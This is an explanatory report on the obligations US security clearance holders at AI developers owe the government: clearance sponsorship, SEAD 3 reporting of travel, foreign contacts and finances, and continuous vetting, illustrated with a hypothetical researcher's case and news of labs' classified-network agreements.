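# What Security-Cleared Employees of AI Developers Owe the US Government

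## Who holds a clearance at an AI developer, and how clearances work

A security clearance is a decision by the US government that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Agencies make this decision about their own officials and soldiers, and about employees of private companies that do classified work. Those companies now include AI developers. Several have agreed to run their models on the military's classified networks, and some of their engineers, safety researchers and security staff hold clearances.

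A cleared employee takes on personal duties to the government that the employer cannot waive. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), in force since June 2017, lists what "covered individuals" must report, from foreign travel to certain behavior of cleared colleagues. Covered individuals are people, including contractor staff, who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. The secrecy agreements they sign still apply after they leave the job. Companies have their own obligations under the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a part of the Code of Federal Regulations known as the NISPOM rule, which applies to an AI lab doing classified work just as it does to a shipyard.

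### Levels, eligibility and access

The US government classifies information at three levels, according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak. Under the NISPOM rule, that harm is "damage" to national security for confidential information, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. Some material also has extra access restrictions, which apply on top of these levels and don't create a fourth. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analysis, and special access programs protect other particularly sensitive projects. A person with a top secret clearance still needs separate approval from the authority that controls the compartment or program.

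People use "having a clearance" to mean both eligibility and access, which the rule treats separately. Eligibility is the government's judgment about the person. Access is "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". A company may give an employee access only if the employee is eligible at the right level, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know. The company's own clearance also limits access. A firm cleared only for secret work cannot show an employee top secret documents, even if the employee is eligible at that level.

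Need to know is a judgment by someone who holds classified information that another person requires it for a task essential to a classified contract or program. An engineer at a lab might have top secret eligibility and work every day on one military contract, but have no right to read classified material about another contract at the same lab.

The standard nondisclosure agreement, the SF 312, is between the employee and the US government. The company is not a party to it but is responsible for forwarding the signed and witnessed form to the government. If the employee refuses to sign, the company must deny them access to classified information and report the refusal.

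### Why a clearance needs a sponsor

Individuals cannot apply for a clearance on their own. Under the NISPOM rule, a company may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only after it determines that their access is essential to work on a classified contract. It must keep requests to the minimum the work needs and may not use them to build up "a cache of cleared employees", so a lab cannot put its whole research staff through the process in case it wins a contract later. It can request a clearance for a new recruit before they start work if they have accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of the government's approval.

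The applicant fills in a long personal history questionnaire, the SF 86, and supplies fingerprints and proof of citizenship. A company security officer checks that the questionnaire is complete, and may not share it inside the company or use it for anything else. Investigators then examine the applicant's background, more deeply for top secret and SCI than for secret, and some agencies add a polygraph. A government agency decides whether to grant the clearance. While the application is pending, the agency can grant temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year. Applicants have reporting duties even before the decision, because the rule counts people whose applications are still in process as "cleared employees."

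Clearances are generally limited to US citizens. The government can give a foreign national a limited authorization when a contract urgently needs rare expertise and no suitable citizen is readily available, but that authorization cannot cover top secret or intelligence information. At a lab that recruits researchers worldwide, the citizenship requirement alone keeps many technical staff out of classified work.

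A lab also cannot apply by itself for a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that a company may do classified work. A government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor the lab on the basis that it needs classified information to perform or bid for a contract. The lab must exist under US law and be located in the United States, and foreign owners or investors must not have so much influence that clearing it would go against the national interest. A cleared company needs a second approval to keep classified documents on its premises, so a lab can hold a facility clearance while its cleared staff read all classified material at government sites.

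Some people at AI companies may hold clearances unrelated to the company. The NISPOM rule leaves agencies free to grant access directly to anyone they designate, and an agency that hires a consultant handles that person's clearance itself. The case of Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell where a clearance came from. CBS News reported in November 2026 that Huang still held one. In *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions*, The Steady State and Cash (2026) asked which agency had granted it, and whether it came from classified work at Nvidia or from a separate government role. Even The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, had to put these as questions for Congress.

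The usual link between a clearance and classified government work could also weaken. Constantin (2026) reports in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the National Security Agency (NSA) is considering requiring a clearance for AI research on cryptography.

### From the employee to the government

A cleared company's facility security officer (FSO) directs the security measures that the NISPOM rule requires. The FSO is a company employee who must be a US citizen and hold a clearance at the same level as the company's own. Cleared employees submit their reports to the FSO, and the company sends the reports the government requires to its cognizant security agency, which oversees its classified work.

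Five agencies can fill that role: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. For most companies it is the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. The department delegates the daily work to its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also runs most background investigations.

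Suppose a stranger at a conference abroad approaches a cleared engineer from a lab in a way that suggests a foreign intelligence service is interested. The engineer tells the FSO, and the company reports the contact to DCSA. If the facts point to actual, probable or possible espionage at one of the company's sites, the company must also promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office and a copy to DCSA. An employee who does not trust the company channel can use a government hotline instead. The NISPOM rule requires companies to tell their staff about these hotlines, though it encourages reporting through the company first.

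### Which executives must hold a clearance

The rule requires three officials at every cleared company to hold eligibility at the level of the facility clearance. They are the FSO, the senior management official, and the official in charge of the insider threat program, which gathers signs that someone inside might do harm. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations and cannot delegate accountability for them. One person may fill more than one of these posts. If a new senior management official arrives without a clearance, the company can temporarily exclude that person while the application is processed, but an uncleared person may not hold either of the other two posts, even briefly.

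The company must also list everyone else who holds a majority stake or who can influence its management or its classified work, directly or indirectly. For each of them, the overseeing agency can either require a clearance or let the board exclude the person by formal resolution. In the resolution, the board affirms that the person will not need or have classified information and can be "effectively and formally excluded" from it. A narrower resolution can exclude someone from, for example, top secret information but not secret information.

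The board must also affirm that the excluded person's position does not allow him or her to harm the performance of classified contracts. This is easy to affirm for a passive investor but looks harder for a founder who decides what the company's models may be used for, since a change in that policy could stop a classified project overnight. How agencies have settled this at particular labs is not public.

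A company can also place its classified work in a subsidiary. The agency then processes the parent and subsidiary separately, and the parent needs a facility clearance only if the agency requires one. The executive who must hold a clearance may therefore be the head of the subsidiary, while the parent's chief executive holds none.

### Cleared staff at AI developers

No AI developer publishes how many of its employees hold clearances. The NISPOM rule may be part of the reason. It bars a company from using its facility clearance "for advertising or promotional purposes", although the company may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. That wording does not forbid publishing a headcount, but it helps explain why job advertisements are among the best public evidence.

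OpenAI's industrial security team, which supports the company's classified work, has advertised for someone to run clearances from day to day. The duties in the undated posting, *Personnel Security Specialist*, include verifying clearances, requesting access for employees, briefing people when they join or leave a program, and guiding staff through "reportable events". The specialist also watches for reportable information and potential security concerns, and escalates them promptly. Applicants need active top secret eligibility and current access to SCI. The pay is $126,000 to $175,000 plus equity.

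The posting names the systems in which this person keeps records, and most of them belong to the government:

- The Defense Information System for Security (DISS) holds clearance records for the Department of Defense. Companies use it to check a person's status, request investigations and submit adverse information, which is information that casts doubt on someone's fitness to hold a clearance.
- NBIS/eApp is the background-investigation system through which applicants complete the questionnaire.
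- The National Industrial Security System (NISS) is the department's tool for overseeing the companies themselves.

So an OpenAI employee spends part of the working day updating federal files on colleagues, which is ordinary at a defense contractor but newer at an AI lab. The posting also mentions a "high-volume" queue of cases and a backlog to reduce. This suggests more than a handful of cleared staff, but the exact number is unclear because the caseload could include many visits and renewals for the same few dozen people.

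A more senior OpenAI posting, *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, also undated, covers intelligence work. The officer would run security for SCI and special access programs, including setting up and inspecting the secure rooms where staff may handle such material. Candidates must have top secret eligibility, SCI access and a current counterintelligence polygraph when they apply, and must be able to pass a broader polygraph if a government customer wants one. These requirements push a lab toward hiring people who already hold clearances, which in practice means people from the government or older contractors. The two postings make sense only at a company that has a facility clearance or is well on the way to getting one.

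On February 27, 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of Defense to deploy its models in classified settings. The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company promised that cleared engineers would work alongside the government as it used the models, and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be kept "in the loop". OpenAI presented these researchers as one of several safeguards for its limits on use, such as the ban on mass domestic surveillance. The other safeguards included cloud-only deployment and safety software that the company controls.

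So some of OpenAI's safety researchers have, or were to have, personal obligations to the government while helping to check how it uses the models. It is unclear how many there are and how much they can see. OpenAI lists the promise among the things the agreement includes, but it does not appear in the contract language the company quoted. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* noted that the full text of OpenAI's and Google's agreements was still not public in May.

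In a March 2 update, OpenAI added that the Department of Defense's own intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. The senior security posting mentions customers across the intelligence community. This does not necessarily contradict the update, because the CIA and several other intelligence agencies are outside the department, and the posting is undated, so it may have been written after a new agreement.

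Other developers followed in early May 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early coverage listed seven, and Oracle (2026) dated its announcement May 1. The companies are to provide their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks handle information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

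It is hard to tell from these agreements how many of a developer's staff need clearances. Anyone who could see classified prompts or documents while maintaining a model on such a network needs a clearance. But a developer can hand over a finished model and leave much of the operation to a cloud provider with a large cleared workforce. Of the eight, only OpenAI is cited here as describing which kinds of staff it would clear.

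Anthropic was not on the list, which the German broadcaster DW attributed to a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. DW also reported that the other companies' systems would replace Anthropic's Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, so Anthropic had done classified work before the May agreements. Any employees cleared for that work did not lose their eligibility merely because it went to other companies.

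### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

AI labs have also been hiring people who hold or once held clearances from government careers. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia had hired 16. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

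The Revelio figures do not show how many people hold clearances. Counterintelligence staff protect the company's own secrets, such as model weights and research plans, and most of that work needs no classified information, though some of it may. In *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a report on insider-threat hiring, the Chinese business site Huxiu wrote that OpenAI wanted its next senior global security investigator to hold a US government clearance. If that summary is accurate, the investigator may have to handle cases inside the classified programs, or the company may value the vetting a clearance implies.

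Former officials have also joined AI developers' boards and advisory councils. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, to its national security advisory council.

### Access, eligibility and old agreements

What a person at a lab owes the government depends on which of three positions he or she is in.

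Staff who currently have access to classified information have the full set of obligations. They are covered individuals under SEAD 3, they accept continuous checks of their records, and they must protect the classified information they learn. This group includes OpenAI's cleared engineers and industrial security officers.

Staff with eligibility but no access are easy to overlook. When a contract ends or a researcher moves to another team, the company withdraws access because the person no longer has a need to know, but the government's eligibility determination can stay in force. While it does, the NISPOM rule still requires adverse information from or about that employee to be reported to the government. The company can usually restore access later without a new investigation, as long as the employee has stayed with the company, the old investigation is still current and nothing damaging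 has come up. Anthropic may have employees in this position after losing its Pentagon work. So may any lab where an executive obtained a clearance to support the company's facility clearance but has no need to see a particular program.

Former officials whose eligibility has ended no longer file SEAD 3 reports, and a lab cannot show them anything classified until the government makes a new decision. The agreements they signed in office still bind them, and those who worked with SCI signed a separate one with stricter terms on what they may publish. These agreements apply even at a company that does no classified work. A former intelligence officer whose eligibility is still current can also be in a lab's cleared workforce, since a new employer can rely on the existing decision. That person owes both the old duties and the new ones. Neither Ma nor Constantin reported whether Nakasone or Cohen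 has current access.

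## Reporting one's own travel, foreign contacts and finances

*Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3, 2017) requires cleared staff to tell the government about parts of their private lives, such as holidays abroad, close foreign friends and, at the top secret level, marriages and windfalls. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose head sets clearance policy for the whole executive branch, issued the directive. Staff must report a listed activity before taking part in it or, failing that, as soon as possible after it starts. The report goes to the agency that sponsors the clearance, and company employees submit it through their facility security officer (FSO).

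All cleared employees must report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. Those with confidential or secret clearances must also report a short list of other matters, and the list is longer for those with top secret clearances. Agencies can add their own requirements. According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, companies should ask their government customers about extra travel rules for staff with access to SCI or special access programs.

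### How the directive applies to contractors

SEAD 3 requires people to report to "their agency head or designee", but an engineer at an AI lab has no agency head. The NISPOM rule in the Code of Federal Regulations addresses this by extending SEAD 3 reporting to all cleared contractor staff. In August 2021, DCSA announced Industrial Security Letter 2021-02, which explains the details (DCSA, 2021). The letter narrows some duties, adapts others to companies and adds a few.

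The directive appears not to have changed since it took effect in June 2017. Jones still quotes the 2017 text as the current rule in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a July 2026 guide for the job site ClearedJobs.Net. According to Jones, though, DCSA revised the 2021 letter in May 2024. The letter has less legal weight than the directive or the NISPOM rule. A notice at the top of DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter 2026-01* (2026), on a different subject, states that that letter's contents lack "the force and effect of law", and the 2021 letter presumably has the same standing.

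DCSA also specifies who has to report. The directive refers to people with access to classified information, but DCSA's guidance for companies, *The NISPOM Rule*, bases the duty to report on eligibility. A researcher with top secret eligibility who currently sees only secret documents must follow the reporting list for top secret. Someone whose access ended with a contract must still report foreign holidays as long as the eligibility lasts. In their presentation *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, Exum and McEllen (2024) advise companies to mention applicants' reporting duties in the letter of intent they send to recruits.

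### Foreign travel

Under the directive, each agency makes its own rules for official travel. Before an unofficial trip, a covered individual must submit an itinerary and receive approval. The directive discourages unplanned border crossings, however short, into countries that are not on the itinerary. The traveler must report any change from the approved itinerary within five business days of returning.

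There are a few exceptions:

- Puerto Rico, Guam and other US territories do not count as foreign.
- A traveler can report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico afterward, within five business days of returning. A planned day trip gets no such exemption.
- In an emergency, the traveler must at least tell a supervisor before leaving, and preferably a security officer as well. The full report is due within five business days of returning.
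- An agency can waive advance reporting and approval under conditions it defines, for example for staff who cross the same border every week.

The agency can also refuse a trip that "presents an unacceptable risk" if it cannot reasonably ensure the safety of the employee or of classified information. An employee who goes anyway can lose their clearance.

Under the letter, a contractor's trip is official only if it directly supports a US government contract and the government is the ultimate customer. A lab employee who flies to a foreign office to work on a commercial product is therefore traveling unofficially, even though the employer ordered and paid for the trip. If the employee adds a weekend with relatives to an official trip, the weekend is reportable.

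The letter also turns approval into something close to a formality. As Exum and McEllen describe it, the Department of Defense treats a contractor's trip as approved once four things have happened:

1. The employee notifies the company before leaving or, if that did not happen, within five business days after the trip.
2. The employee submits a complete itinerary, and the company reports the trip to the government.
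3. The company gives the employee a government leaflet of travel safety tips.
4. If the destination appears in the intelligence community's worldwide threat assessment, the company arranges a briefing with a DCSA counterintelligence agent.

No official has to approve the trip. The list of countries for which travelers need a briefing may be out of date, because DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid* (2022), a checklist for facility security officers, links to the 2018 edition of the threat assessment. That edition includes Mexico, but the checklist exempts trips there from the briefing.

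DCSA had practical reasons for keeping this simple. It oversees more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities, and companies objected to entering each holiday separately in DISS, the Defense Department's clearance database. The law firm Wiley reported in *DoD Proposes Amendments to National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* that commenters on the rule also found it unclear when they had to report travel and who approved it. The department delayed travel reporting for contractors until August 24, 2022, and built a tool that lets an FSO upload many employees' trips at once.

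Companies using the tool must file reports at least every 30 days. Exum and McEllen give a limit of 120 days for combined reports on people who travel routinely. Employees must still tell the FSO before each trip, but under either limit the government may not hear about a one-week trip until the traveler is home. Its power to refuse such a trip is of little use unless the FSO raises a concern early.

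Appendix A of the directive lists the information a travel report must contain, where available and applicable. Before the trip, the employee supplies the full itinerary and dates, the carriers, passport data and an emergency contact. He or she also names any foreign traveling companions and lists planned contacts with foreign governments, companies or citizens, giving the reason for each contact. After the trip, the employee reports any unplanned contacts of the same kind, suspicious incidents, and trouble with customs or the law.

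The planned contacts may be the most revealing part of a researcher's report. A report on a week of business meetings could name the foreign companies that a lab is talking to, and the lab's own security officer would enter the report in a federal database.

### Foreign contacts

The directive defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or US national. This includes green-card holders, even after decades in the country, but not dual citizens who hold US citizenship.

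Any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence organization is reportable, even if it happens only once. The directive also requires employees to report a continuing association with a known foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact", and any contact with a foreign national that involves "the exchange of personal information". Both requirements apply whether the two people met in person or online. Limited or casual public contact is exempt unless another part of the directive requires a report.

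The second test was new in 2017, according to ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019). Read literally, it could apply to a conversation with a stranger on a plane about each other's children. The industrial security letter makes it much narrower. For contractors, an exchange is reportable only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The employee knows the foreign national's name and nationality.
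- The employee has given out information that the public could not be expected to find, and that he or she would not willingly make public.
- The contact recurs or is likely to.

DCSA's guidance also excludes small talk, details given in an ordinary purchase, and personal information that an employee shares for work on the employer's behalf. In Jones's example, an engineer who discusses a subsystem every week with a colleague from an allied country has nothing to report until the conversation turns to something like a home address or a child's school.

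Other agencies interpret the same words differently. Jones notes that the State Department's manual expressly drops the requirement when there is "only an exchange of personal information". A former diplomat who joins a lab could therefore follow State's rule out of habit and fail to make a required report.

At an AI developer, the foreign contacts that matter most are coworkers. Asked about a parent company's foreign staff and about foreign customers, DCSA wrote that employees typically need not report them. Employees must report them if the relationship involves affection, intimacy or an obligation beyond work, or if it moves outside work and the two exchange personal information. DCSA is most concerned about personal information that could help a foreign intelligence service target someone the service knows is cleared. So a researcher need not report every teammate with a foreign passport,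 but might have to report one who becomes a close friend.

That can still mean a lot of reports. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure overstates the share of colleagues who could be reportable, since it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. No lab publishes its own numbers. But the naturalized citizens can get clearances, and they are more likely than other cleared staff to have a second passport, or parents, old friends or bank accounts abroad. At a lab, the contact rule can apply to an employee's closest friends at work, and even to a spouse, whereas it may come up only now and then in a shipyard with a mostly American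 workforce.

A contact report must give the foreign national's name, citizenship and occupation, whether the relationship is personal or business, its current status, how long it has lasted and how often the two are in touch. The directive does not require the employee to tell the other person about the report. A foreign researcher at a lab could therefore appear in a US government file without applying for a clearance, because a cleared friend reported the relationship as required.

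After the first report, the employee has to update it only if there is "a significant change in the nature of the contact". Jones describes a 2024 decision by a Defense Department appeal board about a contractor who had ended a relationship with a foreign woman on an FBI agent's advice. He later flew across the country to see her and resumed the relationship, which the board called "inarguably" a significant change. He had reported the relationship to an earlier employer, but the board held that he still had to inform the new one. AI researchers change employers often, so they may need to report the same contacts again.

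The rule is to report a contact "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. Many guides give five business days, but as Jones points out, that limit applies only to travel.

### Extra duties at secret and top secret

The table shows what the directive adds at each level and gives the directive's paragraph numbers. The secret column also applies to confidential information and to the Department of Energy's "L" access, and the top secret column also applies to the department's "Q" access.

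| What happens | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for or receiving foreign citizenship | Report (G.1.a) | Report (H.1.d) |
| Applying for, having or using a foreign passport or identity card for travel | Report (G.1.b) | Report (H.1.e) |
| Someone tries to get protected information through elicitation, blackmail or similar means | Report (G.2.a) | Report (H.2.a) |
| A media contact seeks protected information | Report (G.2.b) | Report (H.2.b) |
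| Arrest | Report (G.2.c) | Report (H.2.c) |
| Bankruptcy, or a debt more than 120 days overdue | Report (G.2.d) | Report (H.2.d) |
| Alcohol or drug treatment | Report (G.2.e) | Report (H.2.h) |
| Garnishment, or an unusual infusion of assets of $10,000 or more | Not listed | Report (H.2.d) |
| Direct involvement in foreign business | Not listed | Report (H.1.a) |
| Foreign bank account | Not listed | Report (H.1.b) |
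| Foreign property | Not listed | Report (H.1.c) |
| Voting in a foreign election | Not listed | Report (H.1.f) |
| Adopting a child who is not a US citizen | Not listed | Report (H.1.g) |
| Foreign roommate for more than 30 calendar days | Not listed | Report (H.2.e) |
| Cohabitant | Not listed | Report (H.2.f) |
| Marriage | Not listed | Report (H.2.g) |

"Protected information" in the table means classified information and anything else that a law specifically prohibits people from disclosing. The elicitation rule may therefore not apply if a stranger tries to coax an unclassified training method out of a researcher at an AI lab, because the law does not clearly forbid the owner of a trade secret to disclose it. The researcher would still have to report the approach if the stranger seemed to work for a foreign intelligence service.

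The media rule is similarly limited. It requires a researcher to report an interview about AI safety only if the journalist seeks protected information, whether or not the researcher answers. The directive defines media broadly enough to include a blogger or podcaster who covers national security.

Most of the items reportable only at top secret concern family, property or money, and many are routine for people who grew up abroad. A naturalized researcher, for example, would have to report a savings account in Toronto, a share of a parent's house in Canada, and voting in a Canadian election. For foreign property, Appendix A requires the location, estimated value, balance due, purpose, and how the owner acquired it. For a bank account, it requires only the institution and the country. Employees must also report a spouse or cohabitant of any citizenship, including that person's date and place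 of birth.

The industrial security letter adds duties that the directive does not list, and they apply at every level. Staff must report cryptocurrency that they know a foreign state backs or manages, and any wallet they know is on a foreign exchange. Holdings in a widely diversified fund are generally exempt. Staff must also report certain mental health events, such as a hospitalization or a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, and any condition that they feel substantially impairs their judgment or reliability. The letter does not list ordinary counseling among these events.

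### A conference, a shared flat and a stock sale

Suppose a researcher at a US lab has top secret eligibility through a Defense Department contract. She shares an apartment in San Francisco with a colleague from the lab, a French citizen with a green card. The two fly to Vienna for a machine-learning conference, where she presents a paper on the lab's commercial models and has a scheduled meeting with a German company. That month she also sells $200,000 of her shares in the lab.

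**The trip** is reportable under paragraph F.1.b. Although the lab pays for it, the travel is unofficial because the paper does not directly support a government contract. She has to give her FSO the itinerary before she leaves, name her flatmate as a foreign traveling companion, and list the meeting with the German company. If she makes an unplanned afternoon trip to Bratislava, she must report this deviation from her itinerary within five business days of returning. The exemption for day trips covers only Canada and Mexico.

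The directive is less clear about the people she meets at the conference. Appendix A calls for reporting both planned and unplanned contacts with foreign citizens, and DCSA's checklist repeats this without a minimum threshold. Taken literally, that would include every foreign citizen who stopped at her poster. The exemption for casual public contact should cover most of them, but it applies only where no other requirement in the directive does, and Appendix A could count as such a requirement. The sensible reading is that she reports arranged meetings and any encounter that became personal or seemed suspicious. ODNI's briefing on the directive, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, warns that foreign intelligence services may target cleared people through someone who "shares your interests at a professional conference".

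Sharing the flat becomes reportable under paragraph H.2.e once the two have lived there together for more than 30 calendar days. The flatmate's green card makes no difference, and the lenient approach to coworkers does not apply, because this rule concerns where people live. The directive calls for planned activities to be reported in advance, so a researcher who signs a one-year lease should probably report the flatmate before moving in. The roommate rule would not apply if they had shared only a rented flat in Vienna for the week.

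With secret eligibility, she would have no duty to report him merely as a roommate. She might still have to report him as a contact under paragraph F.2.b.2, which applies at every level. A roommate usually learns private things, such as health problems or family quarrels, and the contact recurs daily, so all three of the letter's conditions are probably met. If they become a couple, he is a cohabitant under H.2.f rather than a roommate, and she must report that too. The directive distinguishes people who share "bonds of affection, obligation, or other commitment" from people who live together for convenience, but it doesn't specify when a roommate becomes a cohabitant.

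**The stock sale** is probably not reportable, although the amount is twenty times the threshold. Paragraph H.2.d applies to an "unusual infusion of assets" of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance or winnings. DCSA explains "unusual" as a windfall, meaning an unexpected gain that does not compensate the person for a loss or a sale. It expressly excludes employer performance bonuses and documented proceeds from selling personal assets "at a reasonable valuation". On that reading, she has only turned shares she already owned into cash.

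This answer has two weak points. First, it relies on a reply on DCSA's website, quoted by Exum and McEllen, and the directive itself never mentions stock. An agency outside the Defense Department could read "unusual" differently, and a one-time sale worth more than a year's salary is unusual in the everyday sense. Second, the price could be in doubt, because shares in a private lab have no public market price. If she sells through a company-run sale at the same price as her colleagues, she has good evidence that the valuation is reasonable. If a foreign investor pays her far more than that, the excess starts to look like a gift, and she would be wise to report it.

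She may want to tell the FSO about an ordinary sale anyway, because cleared colleagues must report "unexplained affluence" and automated checks of her finances may pick up the money. If she puts the money into a bank account in Canada or buys a house in Portugal with it, she must report the account or the house, even though she didn't have to report the sale.

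## Continuous vetting through automated record checks

In addition to using what cleared employees report about themselves, the government runs automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and other records about them, a practice called continuous vetting. If a check turns up something new and serious enough, DCSA looks into it and may reconsider the person's clearance.

Until recently the government reinvestigated clearance holders at fixed intervals, every five to 10 years for roughly 4 million people in the Defense Department's system, according to Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). An arrest could therefore go unnoticed for years. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces these reinvestigations with continuous vetting. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance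 Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of the reform, dates the end of periodic reinvestigations to late June 2026, with a few exceptions. Scheduled reinvestigations had already fallen from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026.

The change reached company employees, including those at AI labs, in April 2026 with DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). They no longer face scheduled reinvestigations, but employees at every clearance level must complete a new questionnaire and sign new releases every five years. A serious alert can still lead to a full reinvestigation. The Department of Energy orders one only when it cannot resolve an alert or a self-report, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), the record of a March meeting between agencies and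 cleared companies.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose police arrest a cleared engineer at an AI lab for drunk driving on a Saturday night.

A cleared engineer at an AI lab is already enrolled in continuous vetting, because the lab's facility security officer submitted her questionnaire and releases. Her enrollment depends on a link in the DISS database between her record and the lab's security office. If she leaves and no other security office takes over the link within 45 days, her status changes to "unenrolled", according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting updates with DISS release 14.5* (2026). Losing access to one classified program would not break the link, so she probably stays enrolled if she remains at the lab after a contract ends.

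DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists seven subjects for the automated checks: terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility. The financial checks look for suspicious transactions, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. DCSA started with criminal and terrorism records and added finance and travel in a second stage, called 1.5. All cleared staff are now at that stage. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives fiscal year 2028 as the expected date for the fuller version, 2.0.

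DCSA might learn of the engineer's arrest through Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and sends a notice when new criminal information matches them. DCSA planned to start enrolling company employees on April 1, 2026, beginning with those whose fingerprints it had collected since May 2018. The rest would follow in two later phases.

DCSA's software compares incoming information with a list of thresholds and creates an alert when something meets one. A misdemeanor arrest is enough, according to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a guide on the ClearedJobs.Net blog. An analyst then validates the alert by confirming that the record belongs to the right person, that it meets the threshold, and that the government has not already evaluated the same information. If the engineer told her FSO about the arrest on Monday morning, as SEAD 3 requires,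 the alert may contain nothing new.

If the alert needs follow-up, DCSA's investigators and adjudicators gather the facts. They may contact the engineer before they contact her employer. According to ClearanceJobs, a participant at a September 2026 meeting of the same advisory committee complained that some queries seemed to go straight to employees, with the FSO involved later. Companies asked DCSA to involve FSOs earlier, partly because FSOs usually have current contact details. DCSA has had trouble reaching some people who have changed jobs.

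An adjudicator makes the decision. DCSA can leave the clearance in place, work with the engineer to deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. Companies complain that they have no reliable timeline for these decisions. An open alert can keep an employee from moving to a new contract or a special access program, even while the employee is still doing classified work elsewhere. According to the March minutes, the average time to adjudicate an alert at the Department of Homeland Security ranged from about 15 to 71 days, depending on the part of the department.

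### Enrollment, alerts and time saved

DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) reported that about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors were enrolled in continuous vetting in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. By the end of June 2026, the program covered 78 percent of everyone the government vets, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Most of the rest hold government jobs that don't involve national security, because agencies enrolled the cleared workforce first.

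Company employees make up about a quarter of the total. Two reports of the September meeting differ on the exact number, probably because one of them swapped two digits. ClearanceJobs gave 984,000, while Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, gave 948,000.

The latest official count of alerts comes from *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It reported that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 per quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in April through June 2025. The Council has published newer data, but only as a chart without numbers. In *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones measured the bars and estimated that alerts peaked at about 125,000 in the summer of 2025 and fell to about 53,000 in the first quarter of 2026. The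 Council has not explained the drop.

Jones also cites a Council figure of 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, a lab with 200 cleared employees would have about nine alerts a year. The number could be higher, because the average includes people in less sensitive jobs whose records get fewer checks.

No official source gives the share of alerts that analysts find valid. The Council's chart separates new information from matters that someone had already reported, but it doesn't show whether the alerts were valid. At Homeland Security, 92 percent of alerts were low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, according to Jamison. But the same article reports more than 500,000 alerts at that department in one quarter, several times GAO's figure for the whole government, so the department may be counting raw matches. Follow-up work is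 growing, with DCSA's pending investigations to resolve alerts rising from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

The evidence on time saved consists of two anecdotes from 2021. In one, DCSA received an alert about a fugitive warrant for attempted murder the day after the incident, according to the Department of War. This appears to be the case that Military Times described, in which DCSA validated the alert five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation. In the other, the gap was eight years, according to Inside Defense. Officials chose to publicize these cases, and DCSA has given no average. The saving must also be smaller when an employee promptly reports the event, as the rules require.

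### Legal basis and consent

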